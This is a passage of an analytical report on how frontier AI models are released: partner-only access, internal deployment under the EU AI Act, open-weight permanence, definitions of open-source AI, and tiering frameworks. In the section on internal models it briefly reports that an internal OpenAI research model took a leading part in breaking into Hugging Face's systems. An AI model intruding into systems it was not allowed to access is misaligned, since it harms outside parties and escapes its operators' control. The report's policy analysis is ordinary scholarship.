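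For an ordinary user, the four models were quite similar. All had a chat interface, an API and a custom licence, but prices varied widely, even between the two open models. The chips needed to run DeepSeek-V3 cost $256,000, not counting servers and electricity. The same money would buy about 233 billion output tokens from its API at $1.10 per million, so very few people would save money by running the model themselves. People would do so for privacy or for full control over the model.

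The comparison is less informative about control. It marks all four models "yes" for fine-tuning, although a customer of OpenAI can make only the changes that OpenAI's service allows, while anyone with the Llama weights can make any change. The cost of hardware is also not a dependable barrier to misuse. Running Llama at lower numerical precision cuts the minimum to eight chips, which a criminal can rent by the hour, and a small distilled version of DeepSeek's R1 can run on a personal computer.

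### Trusted-partner access

Some developers now restrict their most capable models to selected organisations. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, because the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and promised up to $100 million in usage credits. One of the flaws the model found had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It would have let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it.

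The argument for this kind of release is that an ability to find flaws helps both attackers and defenders, so it matters who gets it first. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. If the partners fixed their software before then, later attackers would find less to exploit. But the head start is useful only if people can repair flaws about as fast as the model finds them. By the start of June, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and checking, reporting and fixing them had become the bottleneck.

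The argument against it is that it leaves out most defenders. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which first had to meet security requirements. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need such tools. Two hundred partners are 0.1% of 200,000, but they serve many people. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the new partners, a major attack on that partner alone could affect more than 100 million people. Still, a small hospital that runs its own outdated software gains nothing from a partner's repairs to different software.

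In the same announcement, dated 2 June, Anthropic wrote that a general release would need robust safeguards, which it did not yet have and, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. It wanted these safeguards to be both strong and precise. One week later it announced Fable 5 for the public. Anthropic seems to have made this release possible partly by accepting less precision, since many users complained that the filters blocked too much. Vetted organisations could still apply for broader access. In October Anthropic divided its Cyber Verification Program, which gives security professionals access with fewer restrictions, into three tiers.

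In late June, the US government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI complied but, Cybersecurity Dive reported, objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users and defenders. Trusted-partner access lasted about two weeks before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly on 9 July, Axios reported. Anthropic, by contrast, had no plan to release Mythos Preview itself to the public.

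Whoever chooses the partners has considerable power. Solaiman warned in 2023 that gating leaves critical decisions to the organisation that releases the model and so adds to the concentration of power. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) makes a similar point about the cybersecurity industry, where access to models has become a competitive advantage alongside talent and data. A security firm that a developer turns down may have to compete with firms the developer accepted. Executive Order 14409 also provides for trusted partners and gives the government a part in choosing them.

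### Models that stay inside the company

Internal deployment means a developer makes a model available only within its own organisation. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, points out that internal deployment can be temporary or permanent. OpenAI staff had access to GPT-4 six months before the public did. Some researchers still call a model internal when a few outside experts can use it, so this category can overlap with trusted-partner access. Employees may use an internal model for legal or personnel work, but Pistillo is more concerned about its use in designing and training the next models.

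A model kept inside a company can still harm outsiders, even though they can't misuse it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in.

It is unclear whether the EU AI Act covers a model used only internally. The Act applies to providers that put an AI system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". A company that gives its staff in Dublin an internal coding assistant appears to do this. For general-purpose models, however, the Act refers only to placing them on the market, and the duty to test for systemic risk applies to the model rather than the system. The Act's exception for research before release may also exclude some internal models.

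Recital 97 connects the two sets of rules by treating a model as placed on the market when its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The recital makes an exception for models used in purely internal processes. As the law firm Weil summarises it in *Are you a GPAI model provider*, the exception applies only if the model isn't essential for providing a product or service and doesn't affect individuals' rights. Weil concludes that the Act generally doesn't apply to models that a company uses only internally.

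Much depends on what "essential" means. Suppose an unreleased model writes most of the code for a company's public chatbot. The company could argue that its engineers would manage without the model, only more slowly. A regulator could reply that the chatbot would not exist in its current form without it. The European Commission seems to accept that internal use can sometimes count as placing a model on the market, since Freshfields, another law firm, finds a case of internal use among the Commission's examples. Weil's conclusion looks right for most companies, but a frontier developer whose internal models help build its products can't safely rely on it.

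Pistillo argues for wider coverage. On his reading, the Act covers any model or system deployed internally unless the company developed and deployed it solely for scientific research and development. A model that also drafts contracts would be covered, but one used only for AI research might not be, even though AI research is the use that concerns him most. Location also matters. If only staff in California use a model, anyone arguing that the Act applies would have to show that the model's output is used in the EU or find some other connection to the EU.

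The Act is clearer about models intended for release, because the provider's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks begins during development. But developers don't always know in advance whether they will release a model. Sharing a model with trusted partners probably counts as placing it on the market if any of them are in the EU, because the first supply there in the course of a commercial activity counts, even if it is free.

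These questions became urgent on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to inspect models and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Lawyers still disagree about how far the power extends. A Chinese legal commentary, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), calls the exception for research before release a loophole. Andrš warns companies that what they keep in-house may still be in scope. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident but may not cover future incidents.

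California's SB 53 is more explicit, requiring large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk "resulting from the internal use" of their frontier models, even if they never release those models. According to Huxiu, the main disclosure duties in the American state laws still begin at deployment. So the public may learn how a company handles internal risks in general without learning that a particular model exists.

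### Why nobody can recall published weights

A developer can withdraw a hosted model quickly, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026. Three days after the company announced Fable 5, the US government ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied by switching off both models for every customer. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after the company agreed to cooperate on security and report malicious activity.

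No company could have obeyed such an order for published weights. A downloaded copy is complete and works without contact with the developer. Websites such as Hugging Face can delete their copies, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misuse, but a determined person can find the files elsewhere or keep a copy they already have. The developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it, and an attacker has reason to keep the flawed one. Products that other companies build on the weights also inherit the flaws.

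Permanence also has advantages. Some European lawmakers described Washington's ability to shut off the Anthropic models as a "kill switch". A hospital that runs a downloaded model can keep using it whatever happens between the developer and a government.

Publishing weights also changes what safety tests have to measure. A test of a hosted model can include its filters, because every user has to go through them. Once the weights are public, users can remove the filters and fine-tune the model to stop refusing requests. A test of the original model then only shows how it behaves for people who don't modify it, and developers are rarely worried about them. Tests of a model with public weights need to measure what it could do after a capable attacker has modified it.

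OpenAI tried to answer this question before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It fine-tuned them as an attacker might and reported that even these versions did not reach its threshold for high capability, though the margin was not very large. Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that the larger model scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of OpenAI's leading closed models on practical biology questions. Other open-weight models did about as well, which limited how much the release could add to what was already available, but OpenAI accepted that it could add something.

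This method is much better than testing only the original model, but it depends on the testers being at least as good as later attackers, who have more time and can use techniques unknown at release. Better scaffolding can also make the same weights more capable. A developer that finds such a problem in a hosted model can add a filter or withdraw the model, but with public weights it has to get the decision right before release. It therefore needs a wider margin of safety for the same test result.

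Developers can reduce this risk before release by removing dangerous material from the training data. Bengio and colleagues report that this can be ten times as effective against harmful fine-tuning as defences added after training, although it may weaken useful abilities. They also suggest releasing a model to progressively larger groups. Moonshot hosted Kimi K3.1 Pro for 12 days before publishing the weights, which gave outsiders some time to find problems while the company could still hold the weights back.

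## What counts as an open model

Developers that publish a model's weights usually call the model "open source". Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most such frontier models are only open-weight, because their developers don't release the training data or training process. Concordia AI and Z.ai, the company behind GLM-5.3, produced the framework together. Its profile of Z.ai still uses the "open source" label, crediting the company with China's "first open-source trillion-parameter model".

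Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. An open-source model also comes with the freedom to use, study, modify and share it. People disagree about what a developer must publish besides the weights so that users can exercise those freedoms.

### Why the software meaning doesn't carry over

Programmers write software as human-readable source code, which a compiler turns into the program a computer runs. Someone with only the finished program can use it but will struggle to change it. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, therefore requires developers to supply the source code. Its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* quotes the rule that developers must provide "the preferred form in which a programmer would modify the program".

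A model has weights, code, data and documentation, and none of these plays quite the same role as source code. The training data could be considered the source because it shapes the weights, much as source code determines the finished program. The weights could also be considered the source, since developers usually change a model by fine-tuning them, which costs far less than going back to the data and retraining.

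Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, raised both possibilities after a meeting of more than 40 researchers and practitioners, and didn't choose between them. They also noted that if some of the training data turns out to be fraudulent, or people withdraw consent to its use, there is no simple way, including fine-tuning, to remove it from the weights without retraining the model. The preferred form for modifying a model therefore depends on the change someone wants to make.

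Software licences don't fit weights very well either. White, Haddad and colleagues (2024), in *The Model Openness Framework*, argue that weights are data and need an open-data licence. They warn that a developer who publishes weights under a software licence such as Apache 2.0 might later be able to demand royalties. No court had settled that question when they wrote.

### Three tests of openness

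Version 1.0 of the Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Definition* requires a developer to let anyone use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose. The developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system". This information must include where all the data came from, how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it, and where to get any data that is public or for sale. The definition does not require developers to release the data itself, but in its FAQ the Initiative takes a stricter position and says they must share any data they can legally pass on.

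The Model Openness Framework, a project of the Linux Foundation, lists 16 components and sorts models into three classes:

- **Class III, Open Model:** the architecture, final weights, evaluation results, a technical report, and short descriptions of the model and its data, called a model card and a data card.
- **Class II, Open Tooling:** all of this plus the code for training, running and evaluating the model, the evaluation data, and supporting software.
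- **Class I, Open Science:** all of this plus the training data, the code that processed it, a research paper, training logs, and copies of the weights from intermediate stages of training.

Developers classify their own models, and others can dispute the result. Every required component needs an open licence, so a single restriction on how people may use the weights keeps a model out of all three classes. White and colleagues insist that their classes measure how complete a release is, and that each licence is either open or not. The Initiative's definition is pass or fail. Tse and colleagues' description of both the framework and the definition as treating openness as a spectrum is therefore not quite accurate.

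The EU AI Act uses its own test of openness to decide whether a provider is exempt from some of the Act's duties. The provider must release the model under a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute it, and must publish the weights and information about the architecture and how to use the model. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines, copied on PPC Land, rule out licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, forbid redistribution, or require further permission above a certain number of users. The provider also can't charge for the model or offer it only on a website that carries paid advertising, but it can sell optional support or a premium version.

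| | Open Source AI Definition | Model Openness Framework | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Required | Required in every class | Required |
| Training code | Required | Classes II and I | Not required |
| Training data | Full description, and the data itself where legally shareable | Data card in every class, full data in Class I | Not part of the test, but a public summary is a separate duty |
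| Other documentation | None listed | Model card, technical report and evaluation results | Capabilities, limitations and instructions for use |
| Restrictions on use | None | None | Only proportionate safety terms |
| Commercial use by others | Must be free | Must be free | Must be free |

The three tests treat safety restrictions differently. A licence that forbids people from using a model to develop weapons could pass the EU test but would fail the Initiative's, which requires freedom to use the model "for any purpose". The Commission's guidelines aren't entirely consistent on this. One paragraph allows only limits on use that ensure attribution and sharing on the same terms, while a later one also allows safety terms that are proportionate and don't discriminate.

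Other licences are hard to classify under the guidelines. For example, a licence might let everyone use a model but require products with more than 100 million users to display the model's name. The guidelines allow attribution requirements but not restrictions that depend on the number of users, and this clause is both. The clause should probably be allowed, since no one has to ask for permission or pay.

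### Llama, DeepSeek and OLMo

Three well-known model families show how much the tests differ. Llama 2 is one of Meta's language models. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025. OLMo 3.1 is a 32-billion-parameter model that the non-profit Allen Institute for AI released in December 2025.

| | Llama 2 | DeepSeek-R1 | OLMo 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Public | Public | Public |
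| Training data | Withheld | Withheld | Public |
| Licence | Meta's own, with limits on use | MIT | Apache 2.0 |
| Open Source AI Definition | Fails | Fails | Very likely passes |
| Model Openness Framework | No class | Strictly, no class | Probably Class I |
| EU test | Fails | Probably passes | Passes |

The Initiative's volunteers reviewed Llama 2 and found that it failed. White and colleagues also don't count its licence as open source. The licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission from Meta, a kind of condition that the Commission rules out.

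R1 has a much better licence. According to the Initiative's forum discussion *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek released both R1 and a 2025 version of V3 under the MIT licence, a standard open-source software licence with very few conditions. But Blankvoort and Dingemanse (2025), who examined each component of the release, found that DeepSeek had not disclosed its training data and had published far too little code for anyone to repeat the training. R1 therefore doesn't meet the Initiative's definition. They also found no data sheet, so on a strict reading R1 doesn't even reach the Linux Foundation's lowest class.

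R1 can still pass the EU test, which doesn't require developers to release data or training code. The main doubt is about documentation. The Commission expects providers to publish a model's limitations, and Blankvoort and Dingemanse found none listed in R1's model card, although DeepSeek could publish them elsewhere.

The European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* entry links to the model's training data, weights, code and documentation. An earlier OLMo passed the Initiative's trial, so OLMo 3.1 should too. Its training compute is also only roughly a ninth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. The model has 32 billion parameters and its main dataset has 5.5 trillion tokens, which gives an estimated 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (5.5 × 10^12) ≈ 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

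Meta could bring Llama 2 much closer to passing the EU test by removing a few limits on users from the model's licence, without disclosing anything more about how it trained the model. If the Allen Institute added a similar limit to OLMo's licence, OLMo would fail the test despite its documentation.

### Should open source require the training data?

Blankvoort and Dingemanse argue that nobody can meaningfully inspect, understand or tinker with weights without open data and code. The claim about tinkering is too strong. People routinely fine-tune models without the original data, and Blankvoort and Dingemanse recognise in the same article that researchers can build on DeepSeek's weights this way.

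*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) sets out what researchers can learn from different kinds of release. Weights are enough to evaluate a model or compare it with others. A downloaded copy also stays the same, whereas hosted models change over time, which is a serious problem for researchers. On one test of recognising prime numbers, the performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 varied by up to 60% between their March and June 2023 versions. But researchers who want to explain a model's behaviour sometimes need its training data or code as well. If a model answers a medical exam perfectly, for example, they may need the data to find out whether it had already seen the answers.

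The first of the Open Source Initiative's three main replies is that the volunteers who helped write its definition judged the code for training and processing data to be more important for modifying a model than access to the data. All Things Open, a site about open-source technology, likewise argues that source code gives a computer explicit instructions, while training data influences a model only through patterns.

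The second reply is that the law may prevent developers from releasing their training data. A hospital may be allowed to train a model on its patients' records but not to publish them, and copyright law may allow a developer to train on a book but not to distribute copies. Requiring all the data would confine open-source AI to what the Initiative calls a tiny niche. Under the Initiative's definition, the hospital could instead describe its records in enough detail for another hospital to assemble a similar dataset from its own patients. Open Future's *Copyright challenges in open-source AI development in the European Union* (2026) gives the legal argument some support, reporting that copyright restrictions and legal uncertainty are holding back European groups that build open language models with public money.

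The Initiative's third reply is that open-source software doesn't have to be fully reproducible either. This is hard to reconcile with its demand for enough information to build a substantially equivalent system, especially since it also argues that even developers struggle to repeat their own training runs. Even with the training data, few people could afford to rebuild a model the size of OLMo 3.1, which would cost several hundred thousand dollars at the computing prices Heim and Koessler used. They could still search the data, which costs little and is often what a researcher needs.

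The legal argument is the strongest, but it also gives companies an excuse to withhold data. Blankvoort and Dingemanse suspect that DeepSeek keeps its data private because careful data selection is its main advantage over competitors. The Initiative allows developers to withhold data only for legal reasons they can explain, but it doesn't certify individual systems, so a company's claim that it can't share its data may go unchallenged. Requiring a full description of the data seems a fair compromise. DeepSeek and Meta don't provide even that, so their models wouldn't count as open under either side's definition.

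### Measuring openness

Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse, language researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands, prefer to measure openness in degrees. In *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, a discussion juliaferraioli started on the Initiative's forum, they argued that a single yes-or-no definition creates a "pressure point" for corporate lobbyists. Their worry is reasonable, but a law still has to define who is exempt. A regulator using a score would need to choose a passing mark, and companies would lobby over that too.

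Liesenfeld and Dingemanse started their index of model openness in July 2023. Their paper *Rethinking open source generative AI* (2024) surveys 45 text and image models whose developers called them open. It checks 14 features of each model, such as whether the developer published the training data, and gives a full point for an open feature and half a point for a partly open one. OLMo 7B Instruct scored 12.5 out of 14. Liesenfeld's summary of the findings, *Towards meaningful open AI* (2024), reports that "open-washing", the use of words like "open" to market models that aren't very open, is widespread.

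Their current project, the European Open Source AI Index, ranked 123 models when it was last updated on 27 August 2026. OLMo was fourth, behind YuLan, Apertus and BLOOMZ, which all come from research groups. DeepSeek R1 was 66th, Kimi K2.5 was 82nd, Llama 4 was 86th and Llama 2 was 103rd, although neighbouring models may be tied. Lumo, an assistant from the privacy company Proton, came last. The index includes any model whose developer claims it is open, and when it added Lumo in 2025, it found nothing open about the assistant beyond that claim.

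OLMo also came first in a second index, where Artificial Analysis (2025) gave it the highest score of any model at its launch, 89 out of 100. The middle of a ranking depends more on the choice of features. In July 2025 the European Open Source AI Index used 14 features and placed DeepSeek V3 23rd. It has since dropped two, API access and the availability of a ready-made software package, and V3.2 is now 74th. DeepSeek had done well on API access, so the change of method may explain part of the fall.

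The index is also a poor guide to legal rights. Only one of its 12 current features concerns licences, while six concern documentation, including whether the developers have published a peer-reviewed paper. A model with excellent papers and a licence that forbids commercial use could rank quite high but would fail all three tests. The index is most useful to a scientist or a teacher who wants to know exactly what a developer has published.

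### What the label is worth in Europe

A provider that passes the EU test is exempt from three duties. According to the Commission's guidelines, it doesn't have to keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation for regulators, write documentation for companies that build the model into their products, or appoint a representative in the EU if it is based elsewhere. It must still publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting copyright owners who have opted out of having their work used. The Commission keeps these two duties because releasing a model under an open licence doesn't necessarily reveal much about the data.

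The Act justifies the exemption partly on the grounds that public weights, with information about the architecture and use, ensure "high levels of transparency and openness". But nobody can tell from R1's weights how DeepSeek filtered the training data or which tests it ran before release, and the exemption removes the duty to keep a record of those things for regulators. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, could therefore have less information about how DeepSeek trained R1 than about how a competitor trained a closed model.

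The exemption ends when a model enters the systemic-risk category, usually because its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider then has all the ordinary duties and, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, must also notify the Commission and take steps to make the model safe and secure. This makes sense because publishing information may partly replace sending documents to a regulator, but it can't replace assessing whether a model is dangerous. A free licence doesn't make a dangerous model safer, and the provider can't recall the weights once they are published. The largest Llama 3.1 model exceeds that threshold, so it would have no exemption even under OLMo's licence.

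Below the systemic-risk threshold, R1 and OLMo can get the same exemption. The Allen Institute gets no further relief for publishing OLMo's data, and a company that published its data would help its competitors and make it easier for copyright owners to find their work. The easiest way to qualify is to publish only the weights and basic instructions under a permissive licence and call the model open source. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) notes that companies may use the word "open" to influence regulators as well as customers, and here the word is tied to a legal exemption.

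Cerqueira Da Costa (2026) is only partly right to argue, in *Free, Open, and Untouchable?*, that providers declare their own compliance and regulators can't verify it, since anyone can read a licence and try to download the weights. Checking whether a summary of the training data is accurate is much harder, and the exemption adds to the difficulty because a developer outside Europe no longer needs a representative whom regulators could contact.

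The open-source label could soon be worth more. *Europe and Open Source AI*, a report from August 2026, proposes that the EU fund only projects that meet the Initiative's definition, with extra rewards for those that also do well under the Linux Foundation's framework. The report calls the definition of open-source AI "unsettled" but says Europe should build anyway. OpenUK (2026), a British industry group, reported that the EU was also revising its procurement rules and might give preference to open source in government contracts. R1 and OLMo could both qualify if those rules used the AI Act's test, but only OLMo would qualify under the Initiative's definition.

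## Combining capability tier and release type

A music generator and a model that can plan a cyberattack may both have public weights and the same licence, so a developer can't judge from release type alone how much care to take. Capability tier alone isn't enough either, because which precautions will work depends on how the model is released. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, either of which could help a novice culture a dangerous bacterium. The company that hosts its model can rely partly on filters and account bans, but the one that publishes its weights can't, nor can it count on the model to keep refusing dangerous requests. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of computing. For such reasons, Tse and colleagues conclude that an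 open-weight model should count as crossing a misuse threshold at a lower level of ability than a hosted one.

### The Partnership on AI's grid

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, universities, media organisations and civil society groups, combined capability tiers with release types in October 2023 in *PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*. A developer picks one of three model types and one of four release types on a website, which then displays a list of voluntary practices.

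| Model type | Questions that place a model here | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised narrow purpose | Is it built for a narrow, well-defined task? Are its abilities less useful elsewhere? Is the risk of misuse lower? | Music generators |
| Advanced narrow and general purpose | Could people mistake its output for reality? Could it help with impersonation, disinformation, or chemical, biological or cyber attacks? Is it useful in many contexts? Does it handle several kinds of media? | Text-to-speech, image generators, scientific models, GPT-4, Claude, Llama |
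| Paradigm-shifting or frontier | Is it significantly more capable than the state of the art? Does it use far more parameters or compute than is standard? Does it show self-learning beyond current AI? Does the provider let it run commands or act in the real world? | "Extremely large multimodal models" |

One "yes" answer can be enough to place a model in a type. If a model fits more than one type, the developer should choose the more capable type.

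| Release type | Test |
|---|---|
| Open access | The release includes at least the weights |
| Restricted API and hosted access | People can use the model only through a controlled interface |
| Closed development | Only staff and a few outside testers have access |
| Research release | The release demonstrates research, would need a lot more work before commercial use, or performs worse than commercial equivalents |

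A developer that plans to release a model in stages selects the current stage on the website and returns when the next one begins. The developer should also return after a major update, such as adding video to a text model or connecting it to a live database.

### The negotiations and the claim of consensus

The Partnership's steering committee on safety-critical AI began discussing the subject in 2022. Formal work started in April 2023 with a workshop that IBM co-hosted. A working group continued the work over the summer, with members from Anthropic, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and from research bodies such as the Alan Turing Institute. More than 40 institutions took part. The Partnership published the result for comment about a week before the Bletchley summit.

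In its announcement, Partnership on AI (2023) said that the guidance provided capability tiers and release-type definitions "previously lacking consensus from the AI community". Consensus was indeed lacking, as Anderljung and colleagues, the Frontier Model Forum and Solaiman, with her gradient of release, had all published different schemes that year.

There is less evidence that the grid ended the disagreement. The guidance states that it should not be taken as the view of its contributors or their employers. Markus Anderljung and Joslyn Barnhart both belonged to the working group, and both had just helped write a definition of "frontier" that requires potentially dangerous abilities. The grid's definition requires only a large advance on existing models. People can use two definitions for different purposes, but a company checking whether its model was "frontier" could get a different answer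 from each.

### Twenty-two guidelines and twelve cells

The guidance contains 22 guidelines, which range from testing and incident reports to paying data workers a living wage. How many apply depends on the combination of capability tier and release type.

| | Open | Restricted | Closed | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised | 10 | 11 | 5 | 8 |
| Advanced | 19 | 19 | 5 | 10 |
| Frontier | None | 22 | 8 | 13 |

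The frontier and open cell has no list, only advice that developers start with staged or restricted access and a note that open release may become viable once they have demonstrated adequate safeguards. Three guidelines apply only in the frontier row: developing the model in small, tested steps, writing a plan for testing and risk management (a "pre-systems card") before research begins, and disclosing severe effects on jobs.

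The Partnership on AI's guidance broadly increases with a model's capability, but it increases with availability only up to hosted access. An open release never has more guidelines than a restricted one, partly because a developer has fewer means of control once the weights are public. According to a diagram in the Partnership's summary, however, the guidance "scales up" for both more capable models and more available releases.

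The guidelines can also differ between models that have the same number of them. Specialised and advanced internal models each have five, but looking for new risks and securing the model are optional for specialised models and part of the minimum for advanced ones. Open and hosted advanced models each have 19, but the safeguards differ. The provider of a hosted model should verify who its customers are, limit how many requests they send, and filter content. The provider of an open model should build in safety features that users can't easily remove and publish a licence that forbids harmful uses.

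Both safeguards for open models are weak. The $200 experiment shows how cheaply people can remove some built-in safety features. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites reports that Chinese researchers used a Meta model for military purposes although its licence prohibited this. A licence that restricts use in this way also fails the Open Source Initiative's definition, so a developer who follows the guidance can't meet that definition.

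### What changed in 2024

Many of the public comments concerned companies other than the one that trains the model. Partnership on AI responded in July 2024 with a separate document on open models, and later that year with checklists for three of the twelve combinations of capability tier and release type. Its *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines* explains that these three combinations call for distinct approaches.

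The Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* checklist for advanced open models divides the work among providers, "adapters" who fine-tune a model, hosting services such as Hugging Face, and application developers. This improves on the 2023 version because a small firm that fine-tunes a downloaded model on virology papers now has its own responsibilities, including safety measures suited to its use. The checklist also acknowledges difficulties. For instance, a hosting service that reviewed every model before upload would slow down developers who publish frequent revisions, and it might start to look like a publisher instead of a neutral platform.

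The Partnership on AI's checklist for closed frontier models still has eight guidelines, but it is stricter in places. Hiring independent experts to attack the model, previously optional, is now part of the minimum. The checklist also gives companies with an internal frontier model specific advice on preventing theft. The website lacks this advice because its text under the heading on security vulnerabilities is about the pre-systems card. However, the box describing the checklist's release type mistakenly gives the definition of restricted API access.

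The meaning of "closed" also changed. In 2023 it described confidential development before any public release. The 2024 checklists use it for models that a company builds into its products without releasing them, as social networks do with the systems that recommend posts. The closed checklist has no guidelines on monitoring or reporting incidents after deployment. That made sense when "closed" meant a model still in development, but a model built into a product could affect millions of people.

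### Hard cases for the grid

The website lists GPT-4 as "advanced", although it was arguably the most capable publicly available model in October 2023. The frontier row was for much more capable models. If OpenAI had wanted to publish GPT-4's weights, the website would have given it 19 guidelines but not advised it to start with restricted access. The middle, "advanced" row is also very broad, since it includes both GPT-4 and text-to-speech programs.

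The grid handles narrow biology models better than most definitions of "frontier", which leave them out. It places models for high-consequence scientific fields in the advanced row, even if they do only one thing. But they can't move up to the frontier row, which is for general-purpose models. Even a tool that outperformed every chatbot at designing toxins would stay in a cell that permits open release.

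AI agents cause the opposite problem. One of the website's four frontier questions is whether the provider lets the model run commands or take actions in the real world, and a single "yes" can be enough to classify a model as "frontier". Few products allowed this in 2023, but ordinary assistants now send email or run code. A modest model with an email tool would therefore be "frontier", and the guidance would advise against publishing its weights at first. The question also concerns the system more than the model, so a provider could move the same weights from one row to another by switching a tool on or off.

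The 2024 checklists changed the test for frontier models. In the Partnership on AI's version for restricted frontier models, a model "could be considered" frontier if it meets "at least some" of the criteria, and the criterion about actions now mentions agentic AI. If "some" means two or more, an otherwise unremarkable agent stays in the advanced row. If one is enough, very little has changed. The new wording lets developers use common sense, but two developers could easily classify the same agent differently.

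Release types can overlap as well. A university group that publishes the weights of a fine-tuned chatbot fits both "open access" and "research release". If the model is advanced, either 19 or 10 guidelines apply, depending on which type is chosen. The rule to choose the higher category applies only to model types. It would be sensible to extend it to releases, because nobody can recall the weights under either release type.

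Trusted-partner access is easier to classify. Closed development allows a few outsiders to test a model, but the Project Glasswing partners were using Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own software. That looks like restricted access, so 22 guidelines would apply instead of the eight for closed development.

### Later designs, and who assigns the tier

In the Partnership's grid, a developer mostly chooses its release type first and then finds out what it should do. In later proposals, an assessment of the model tends to come first and determines which releases are acceptable. Seger and colleagues made an early case for this approach in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). As Toh and Jain summarise it, they advised against unrestricted release of the most capable models and proposed staged release and gated access as alternatives.

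Özcan and colleagues want openness to depend on demonstrated safety. They would have government AI safety institutes develop the thresholds and testing methods, and give no fixed list of tiers themselves. Most models could remain open. If a frontier model exceeded the thresholds but had clear scientific value, only approved researchers could download it. Özcan and colleagues compare this arrangement to the UK Biobank's rules for medical data, but the comparison is imperfect because, as Solaiman warned, researchers who have a model's files can pass them on.

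Özcan and colleagues' best argument is about inconsistency between companies. In May 2025 Anthropic added protections to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out a dangerous ability in biology. The same month, DeepSeek published an updated version of R1 with open weights, and by July it scored higher than Opus 4 on a general index. A general index is poor evidence about biology, and Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't match Anthropic's tests. But nobody outside the companies was responsible for finding out whether the two models were equally dangerous.

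In a framework published in November 2026, Tse and colleagues adapt the Shanghai AI Laboratory's green, yellow and red zones to open weights. A developer may publish the weights of a green model, but a yellow one gets a limited release, such as hosted access while the developer decides whether to publish the weights. The zone depends on where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it would enable them to do, and how well society could cope. The last factor is hard to apply to open weights. A model might be acceptable only in countries where companies screen orders for synthetic DNA, but people in other countries can download it too.

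The framework leaves this analysis to developers and names no outside body to assign the zone. Its example of good practice is the release of GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners tested the model before Z.ai offered wider access and finally published the weights. Z.ai co-wrote the framework, so the example is more useful as an illustration than as independent evidence that the method works.

Toh and Jain's MAIAM proposal has three tiers, named after what the systems are for. Tier 1, for learning, may have open weights. Tier 2, for research and development, has controls that tighten as ability rises. Tier 3, for frontier systems and high-stakes work, has no public weights. Each system gets a rating from 1 to 3 for capability (C), autonomy (A), the consequences of errors in its field (D), and its declared use and safety record (S). The highest rating decides:

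T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

Suppose a company offers a small model for operating in financial markets. The model might score 1 for capability, but its declared use puts it in Tier 3, so the company couldn't publish the weights. If another company offered an identical model for teaching, it could be in Tier 1 with open weights, and a trader could download that one. Declared use is therefore a reasonable basis for rules about a service but a poor one for rules about weights.

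Taking the highest rating also makes over-classification more likely. If each of the four ratings had an independent 10% chance of being too high, a system that belonged in Tier 1 would be placed too high about 34% of the time (1 − 0.9^4 ≈ 0.34). The Partnership's "any" test has the same bias. The bias may be acceptable if placing a dangerous model too low is much worse than placing a harmless one too high, but it is a reason to keep the number of criteria small.

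| Design | Models that may have open weights | Who assigns the tier |
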